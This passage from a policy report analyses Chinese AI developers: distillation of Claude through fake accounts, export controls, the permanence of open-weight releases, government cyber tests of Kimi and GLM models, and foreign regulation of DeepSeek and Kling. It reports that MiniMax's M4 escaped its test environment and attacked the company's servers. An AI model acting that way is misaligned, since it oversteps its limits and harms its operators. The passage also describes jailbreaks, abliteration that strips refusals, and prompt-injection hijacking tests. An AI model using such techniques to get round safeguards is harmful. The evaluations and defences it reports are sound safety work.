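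Safeguards may not carry over either. Some are separate filters on the American company's servers, and a laboratory looking for useful answers would presumably discard any refusals it collected.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the most detailed accusations. It said that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

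| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to political questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
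| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but its 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth as many as the examples it used to train its own small models. MiniMax's campaign was far larger. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during it, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

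By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude, and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times February's total for all three companies. The same week, US agencies issued their own advisory against six Chinese companies.

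### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs.

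Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to US claims of IP theft by saying sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and researchers who called the charge "political" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

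Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but a weaker one against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers at the end of K3's training, since MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new model. Moonshot may also have had more time than his dates suggest. Willison (2026) was already quoting Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards on June 10. The US government later barred foreigners from using the model for a time, so July 1 may be when it came back on sale. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models without using Fable.

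Moonshot's official denial was narrow and doesn't settle where K3's training data came from. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, rejected rumours that K3 was a small distilled model or a copy of an existing one, and credited its performance to an original architecture (李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). That architecture is real, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 "experts", 16 of which are used for each token. Moonshot says its new designs make training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. But a laboratory can design an original architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers.

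Distillation probably does not explain most of K3's performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 because he thinks open weights undermine the returns on frontier models, conceded that distillation could not account for it. *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Chinese companies are as good at building models as the leading American ones.

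In September, Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case had involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. If Moonshot was responsible, Kratsios was at least partly right about the copying, though the case still wouldn't show how much K3 gained from it.

China's commerce ministry called the American charges groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself says that laboratories routinely distil their own models. But Anthropic's complaint is about unauthorised use through fake accounts, which the ministry's general defence of the technique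 doesn't address.

It is fairly clear that Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic is a competitor and identified the companies itself, but it says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms, and the US agencies reached similar conclusions. How much the Chinese companies gained is still in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that a count of exchanges doesn't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI.

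### Refusing service and blocking collection

OpenAI began blocking developers in China in July 2024. Anthropic didn't serve China either, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could still use Claude through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. That month Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates.

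An ownership rule stops companies that sign up under their real names, but the laboratories Anthropic accused bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic disclosed the 16 million exchanges five months after it tightened the rule.

Detection has probably achieved more. A single query from a distiller looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for thousands of similar queries across many accounts, all aimed at the same skill. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes stronger measures that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Customers can no longer rewrite earlier parts of a conversation in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning. A two-stage detector looks for bulk collection, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic gives suspected distillers smaller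 quotas and then bans them. It also charges them for some requests that return nothing usable.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the fall in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own early estimate, and it leaves out distillers whom Anthropic fails to detect. Anthropic also warns that the defences may require ordinary developers to change software that edits earlier messages or switches tools in the middle of a session.

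Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new American limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek as another company with stalled models.

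One anonymous source is weak evidence, and a company running late has a reason to blame Washington. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23 and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out eleven days after Anthropic announced its defences, far too soon for them to have affected it much. Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 will be a much better test.

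American companies also share warnings. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It has urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise move to the least protected service. Even if every American company did so, a Chinese laboratory could still distil the best open-weight models, including those of its Chinese competitors.

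### Sanctions over copying

Within hours of Kratsios's accusation, Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List. Zhou found that Washington had taken no such step by mid-October. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences could reduce the need for government action.

Blacklisting Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but it already has to get its best chips through other countries. Treasury sanctions would go further because they could bar Americans from doing business with Moonshot, including cloud companies that might want to sell access to its models. Neither measure would undo what Moonshot has already learned from Claude. Threatening to impose them might deter the next campaign, but the threat becomes less believable each month that Washington doesn't carry it out.

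Access to American models is also a weak incentive for Beijing to accept a limit. Washington can bar foreigners from a model, as it did with Fable 5, but it has no established way to make Anthropic serve Chinese competitors. Once a laboratory has saved enough of a model's answers, it no longer needs access, so cutting it off again would be a weak punishment.

### Slowing China by slowing the United States

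If Chinese laboratories depend on copying American ones, they should slow down when there is less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to answer the objection that a slowdown in the United States alone would let China win. The group, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, would prefer an agreement with China but thinks Washington shouldn't wait for one.

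Its simplest proposal is a temporary halt, during which American companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A more lasting version would set aside at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old in their AI research. Auditors with access to the companies' internal systems would check compliance.

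The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil and no new methods to borrow or steal. If China got too close, American companies could speed up again.

The group doesn't show how it got from four to eight months to a year, but a simple calculation shows how much dependence that implies. Let L be the American lead in months and d the share of China's speed that comes from American progress. If the United States slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, China slows to (1 − d) + ds. The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, which is (1 − d)(1 − s). China therefore catches up after T months, where

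T = L / ((1 − d)(1 − s))

For a complete halt, s = 0. The table gives the number of months China would then need.

| Dependence (d) | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 75% | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 100% | Never | Never | Never |

If American companies slowed only to half speed, every figure would double. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year implies that a third to two thirds of China's speed depends on American progress.

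This calculation probably favors the argument too much. During a halt, American companies would still sell their existing models, and a Chinese laboratory six months behind could keep distilling those until it caught up. That might take not much more than six months, and only then would the laboratory run out of better models to copy. If d is 50%, it would need about another year to get six months ahead. So in a halt the United States might lose its lead sooner than the group expects, but China's own lead would then grow slowly.

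Nobody has measured d. *America First* makes a similar case for slowing the United States alone, calls it speculation, and asks for research into how much of each foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. Even a good measurement of that share might overstate a company's dependence on American models, because the company may copy only because it is cheaper, when it could pay for its own data and experiments if it had to.

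The main objection to slowing the United States alone is that Chinese laboratories can now innovate and would overtake it. Kimi K3 gives this some support. It ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding, ahead of every closed model there, and copying alone can't easily explain how it beat every model it could have copied. But front-end coding is one narrow skill. Leading the whole field takes many experiments, and China has about a seventh of America's compute to run them on. Chinese companies would probably overtake eventually, but they would advance more slowly than they have while following.

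Washington would also have to notice in time if a Chinese company was about to take the lead. The company could keep its best model on its own servers, and American officials might learn of the model only after they had lost the chance to speed up again. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down the United States alone would gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain many years.

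Blocking distillation weakens the case for slowing the United States alone, because Chinese developers that copy less from American models will slow down less when American companies do. But it should also lengthen the American lead. If the October defences work as well as Anthropic believes, in 2027 American companies could have more time to slow down than they have now.

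## Open-weight models and the limits of recall

A limit on releasing dangerous models has to work before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot can't cut off the people who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro since November, because they run it on machines that Moonshot doesn't control, whereas Anthropic can close a suspected distiller's account on the day it spots one. Once the weights are public, governments and companies can make a model less convenient to use, but they can't recall it.

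### Why a release is permanent

Even the largest models are easy to copy. M4, which MiniMax launched on December 3, has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take up 2.74 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. If MiniMax published them and Hugging Face deleted them an hour later, someone would already have a copy to upload elsewhere.

An open-weight model's safeguards are easier to remove than the model itself. The weights retain the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, though not the filters on a company's servers, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. People can also "abliterate" a model by editing its weights to remove its ability to refuse. This sometimes makes a very large model worse at other things. But *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reported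 a small pilot test in which abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

A developer can instead try not to teach the dangerous skill. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters report. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. People who download the model should find this harder to undo than a refusal, because there is less hidden skill to unlock. But hacking has a lot in common with ordinary programming, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor after the cuts. Someone with the right data could also teach the model what Moonshot left out.

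The main obstacle for a would-be attacker is hardware. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding M4's weights at one byte per parameter would take 20 of them. A criminal group could rent that many, but someone with only a laptop could not run the model. Cloud companies therefore still have some control over who uses the largest models, at least until somebody distils them into smaller ones.

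### What outsiders can still influence

| Who | What they can do after a release | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Remove the file, or make users identify themselves | Copies on other sites and private drives |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run the model, add filters, look for misuse | Private servers and less careful clouds abroad |
| Business users | Test the model, add safeguards or choose another | Users who want it without safeguards |
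| Government buyers | Ban it from their own systems and their suppliers' | Everybody else |

These measures mostly affect people who were unlikely to misuse the model. A licence has the same weakness, because Moonshot could sue a company for breaking it but could never find a gang to sue.

Outsiders have more influence over the next release. Moonshot wants corporate customers, and a cloud company could refuse to offer Moonshot's next model until it had seen safety test results. Just Security, an American law and policy site, published a proposal for testing standards that would apply to every model, open or closed, American or foreign. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could write these standards but couldn't make them binding, so buyers would have to insist on them.

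### What government testers have found

The best-known federal evaluation of a Chinese model is the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by CAISI, part of NIST. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Those results are now several generations old. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

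In July CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a more detailed study of Zhipu's model. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on V8, part of the Chrome browser, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

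None of the publicly available hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email, document or calendar entry that an AI agent will read, worked on GLM-5.2. This result counts against Just Security's claim that no Chinese model would come close to passing a good safety standard, although American models held out better against attacks that CAISI designed for each model. All these tests used only prompts. CAISI warns that they show only the minimum risk, because users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

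Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. After the launch but before the weights were out, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, ran the tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 known flaws in V8, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

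The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

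Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too.

The two agencies published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had no power to stop the release, and Moonshot went ahead under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

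The newest results are more worrying. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared Moonshot's latest model with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. One of them, called Doing Life, had real-time antivirus software and patched machines. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither completed the hardest network.

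AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi as Moonshot sells it, and Kimi did not refuse any requests. Each successful run cost about $42 (Faisal 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can keep trying, although a real defender might notice the failures. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

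AISI published these results about five weeks after the weights came out. The July test was early enough to inform a decision about release, but it was preliminary and covered only hacking. A limit on release would need a longer wait between the hosted launch and the release of the weights, and someone with the authority to extend that wait.

It would also need a better standard than Moonshot's own. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro probably meets that standard, since Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models by November. But those companies can ban a hacker from their models, so Moonshot can follow its own rule and still give attackers an ability they could not previously use freely.

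### Why Washington held back

Objections from American technology companies seem to have kept the Trump administration from acting against Chinese open-weight models after Kimi K3 came out. The administration had taken no steps by September, according to the Center for American Progress. Its testing framework for models is secret, so any account of why it exempted these ones is partly guesswork.

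Chinese models appeal to American start-ups because they are cheap and because a start-up can run one on its own servers and adapt it to its product. A ban would take the models away from these start-ups and from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud customers, but criminals abroad would keep their copies.

Some of the usual worries about Chinese technology are also weaker for open-weight models. A copy of GLM-5.2 can run on an American server without sending data to Beijing, and researchers can inspect it, as Just Security concedes. A developer could still have trained in a hidden backdoor that inspectors might miss.

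The exemption may also be practical, since Washington can press Anthropic for early access to a model far more easily than it can press Zhipu. But American laboratories have good reason to complain when a Chinese model with hacking skills similar to those of their own models can go straight onto Hugging Face.

### The case for openness

The case for open weights goes beyond price. AISI, which has done much to show the dangers of open models, says they also bring benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research. CAISI, for example, could study GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu for permission.

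Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. A company running Kimi on its own servers can't lose access to it the way foreign customers lost Fable 5. Lim and Wen describe how China promotes its models to developing countries as a route to "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology they rely on.

Some Chinese developers argue that openness makes people safer. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, says that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else checks.

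Moonshot has a point, but it matters whether defenders get access before attackers do. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of months. Publishing weights gives both the same tool on the same day, and many organisations take weeks to install a fix. The argument for openness is therefore strong for a model no more dangerous than those already available, but weak for one with a new ability to do harm.

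Delaying the release of a model's weights would keep most of the benefits of releasing them. A hospital that gets M4's weights in March instead of December loses very little, and its software suppliers have three more months to fix their products.

### Beijing's draft export rules

In July, before the latest test results, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Xi called for both openness and control in a speech later that month. Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

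On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws.

Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV account, gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. They could still sell hosted access abroad without registering, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

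M4 exceeds the parameter threshold but probably not the compute threshold. It uses 66 billion parameters for each token, so at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, MiniMax would have had to train it on about 250 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A typical large dataset has 30 trillion tokens, less than an eighth as many. The parameter threshold covers mixture-of-experts models that a compute threshold would miss.

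These rules would let Beijing check weights before they leave the country, which its filing system does not allow. They seem mainly intended to protect Chinese data and technology, but officials could use the same registration to stop a dangerous release.

### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax sells access to M4 on its own servers and has promised to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety tests. It hopes to finish the tests within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026). Moonshot gave a release date when it delayed the weights of its last two models, but MiniMax has not given one.

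The company's account of M4's abilities is alarming. Ma reports that during testing and training the model broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks, and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, and the company then strengthened its defences.

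MiniMax's head of AI safety said that the broken schemes included several that cryptographers had submitted to NIST (AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026)). NIST receives many proposals that never come into use, and human experts have broken some of them too, so this doesn't mean M4 can read bank traffic.

MiniMax has reduced some of M4's hacking abilities in the public version. It will offer a separate Cyber edition to a small number of approved security researchers at what Ma calls "compliant domestic research institutions". So a restriction on public release can leave a dangerous ability with organisations in one country. Foreign governments will reasonably wonder whether China's security services will be able to use it.

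Safety is a plausible motive. MiniMax had good reason to be careful because its model had just attacked the company's own servers. It also weakened the version it sells, which may drive away some customers.

But the delay also helps MiniMax commercially, and claiming that M4 is dangerously good advertises it. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million tokens of output, and no cloud company can offer M4 for less until the weights are published. M4 matches Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index from Artificial Analysis, where MiniMax's previous model scored less than half as much (iFeng's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026)). A few weeks as the only seller of a popular model would be welcome after the previous launch, which brought heavy criticism of the company's pricing, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*.

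The evidence for state direction is circumstantial but fairly strong. The abilities MiniMax withheld closely resemble those in the draft export rules, and only Chinese institutions will get them. MiniMax was also one of the first two companies to register under the new policy, and according to Yuyuan Tantian, it gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. This suggests Beijing doesn't oppose MiniMax's open releases in general, though it is unclear whether the approval covers M4.

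The most likely explanation is that MiniMax had a real scare and also knew what Beijing was about to restrict. Its next steps should make the motive clearer. If it names the outside testers, publishes their findings and then releases the weights or explains why not, safety was probably the main reason. If the tests go well but the weights stay private until a newer model, such as the M4.1 already in development, replaces M4 in its paid service, a commercial motive would be more likely.

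State direction would look more likely if Moonshot and DeepSeek soon withheld the same abilities and offered them to the same institutions, or if MiniMax refused a foreign laboratory that met all its other conditions. It would also help to know who first heard about the flaws M4 found, because a company concerned mainly with safety would quickly tell the code's maintainers, wherever they live.

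## Rules for Chinese AI services sold abroad

Foreign governments can't control how MiniMax trains M4 in Shanghai, but they can set conditions for selling it to their own citizens. A company can comply, pay the fines or leave the market. Its choice depends mostly on how much money it makes there and whether the government can block something it needs, such as an app store listing or a payment account. Such rules therefore put much less pressure on DeepSeek, which gives its models away and has little to lose abroad, than on Kuaishou, which sells Kling subscriptions around the world.

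### Italy, South Korea and the DeepSeek app

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act. On January 28, 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, it asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

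The Garante disagreed. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), relies on an article of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that covers foreign companies offering services to people in the EU. The Garante found that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, published its privacy policy only in English and stored users' data in China without the safeguards the law requires. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

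The app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores by then, but the Garante found that the website still worked for people who already had accounts. It is unclear how many Italians stopped using DeepSeek.

DeepSeek soon became more cooperative. Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, AGCM, opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make up false statements, known as "hallucinations". AGCM tried to notify the company in April 2025 and got no reply. By September DeepSeek had hired lawyers in Milan and offered the commitments set out in AGCM's *DEEPSEEK/INFORMATIVA SU "ALLUCINAZIONI"* (2025). The commitments include terms of use in Italian, a permanent warning below the chat box and workshops on Italian consumer law for DeepSeek's staff.

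An Italian probe led to the first version of DeepSeek's chatbot for a single country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), a South China Morning Post report. DeepSeek risked a fine of up to €10 million if it broke its promises to AGCM, Italy's competition authority. AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, as it did with similar cases against France's Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026).

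Within a year, DeepSeek went from denying that it operated in Italy to designing a product for Italians. But the two authorities' decisions are hard to reconcile, because a company can hardly run an Italian chatbot without processing Italians' data.

In one of its commitments, DeepSeek told AGCM that it would filter unreliable text out of its training data, train the model on extra question-and-answer pairs and penalise invented answers during reinforcement learning. An Italian consumer authority had therefore obtained promises about how a Chinese company trains its models. But DeepSeek said it had already done some of this, and every chatbot maker wants fewer mistakes anyway. Fang Liang of Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post that the interface changes were fairly easy, while the technical improvements were harder to guarantee.

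South Korea got results faster. About 1.2 million people there used DeepSeek on their phones in the fourth week of January 2025, according to an estimate in PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. The data protection agency suspended new downloads in February. It found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed users' prompts to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company. DeepSeek told the agency it had blocked the prompt transfers as of April 10, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

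DeepSeek also published a privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the agency's other recommendations. Downloads resumed on April 28, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. In about two months, the agency had changed how DeepSeek handled Koreans' data, but its intervention did not affect the model's capabilities.

### Government devices and the American order

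As an employer and buyer, a government can also ban DeepSeek's app from its own phones and computers without showing that the company broke any law. Taiwan, Australia and several American states had done this by February 2025, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers that month. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one American state's order that also covers anyone using the state's wireless networks.

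The US federal government waited longer but went further, using the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, a council of officials reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and can recommend excluding them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and 60 days to appeal an order to a federal court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

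DHS's order on DeepSeek is dated July 24, 2026, but became public only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of its text. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, including other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order excludes national security systems, which a December 2025 law already covered. Agencies can request an exception within 60 days of the order. If DHS counts from the July date, that deadline passed on September 22, four weeks before the public notice appeared.

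The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. But it may have almost no direct effect on use, because no public disclosure shows that any of them was running DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

The effect on suppliers could be larger. Federal contractors have to check whether the products they supply fall under such an order, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products built on DeepSeek are hard to trace. A small company that adapts R1 to read invoices, for example, doesn't have to advertise that it uses the model. Developers can also use Chinese models in training without including them in the final product. Tao cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, alongside other models, while training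 its own system. A software company that wants federal customers may decide it is simpler to avoid DeepSeek altogether.

China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing "national security" and promised to respond to anything that substantively harmed Chinese interests (Zhang 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

### Why American clouds can still offer DeepSeek

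The order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), so Microsoft can keep offering R1 to its business customers.

DHS worried mainly that DeepSeek's own service sends prompts and personal details to servers in China, where the authorities could demand them. Running R1 on Microsoft's servers avoids that problem, and Microsoft can offer it without DeepSeek's help because R1's licence lets anyone run the model or sell access to it. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. That risk would remain on an American server, which may be why the order also covers other companies' products.

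This arrangement protects American data fairly well but gives Washington little power over DeepSeek. If Microsoft dropped R1, its customers would have to find another model, and DeepSeek would lose some publicity but no subscription income. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) describes DeepSeek's models as widely available in the United States and mostly free.

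### Why Kling is easier to reach

Kuaishou generates every Kling video on its own servers, for customers who have accounts and often pay. Kling's annualized revenue was about $240 million in December 2025, according to Kuaishou, and many of its customers live outside China. To collect payment from them, Kuaishou needs app stores and card companies, which have offices in those customers' countries and obey local courts. Kuaishou can also block a celebrity's name or face in one country without changing the service elsewhere.

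Such pressure can work quickly. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, after users had made sexualised images of real women and children with it. xAI restricted what Grok would generate, and both countries restored access within weeks. They could not have got the same result with a model that people ran on their own computers.

In February 2025, Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1, a video model that competes with Kling. The news site 404 Media reported that users were making pornography with it within a day. Strict rules for Kling would make it harder for casual users to produce a fake, but a determined user could switch to Wan.

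### Labels and sexual deepfakes

The labels China has required since September 2025 apply to services for the public in mainland China. Even there, a user can ask for a video without the visible label, and the company may agree if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months.

The EU's labelling duties took effect on August 2, 2026, although lawmakers gave systems already on sale a few extra months. The maker of a video generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) must usually tell viewers it is artificial. Kling sells its subscribers videos without the visible watermark, and it could probably keep doing so in Europe if it left a hidden marker in the file. Hidden markers are of limited use because anyone can film the screen and make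 a copy that may lack the marker.

Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly target the people who make or share them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Early in 2026, Britain made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even without sharing it. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and sharing sexual deepfakes, and EU lawmakers have agreed to add AI systems that produce them to the AI Act's list of banned practices.

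A ban on the tools matters more to Kuaishou than a ban on sharing. The American law would probably impose duties on Kling only where it displays its users' videos, whereas a European ban on tools could apply to the generator itself if it lacked reasonable safeguards.

### Hollywood against MiniMax and ByteDance

In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California over its Hailuo video generator. They argued that MiniMax had trained Hailuo on their films without permission, and that users could get a video of Darth Vader or another of their characters by typing a short request. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". American law allows up to $150,000 in damages for each work that a company wilfully infringes.

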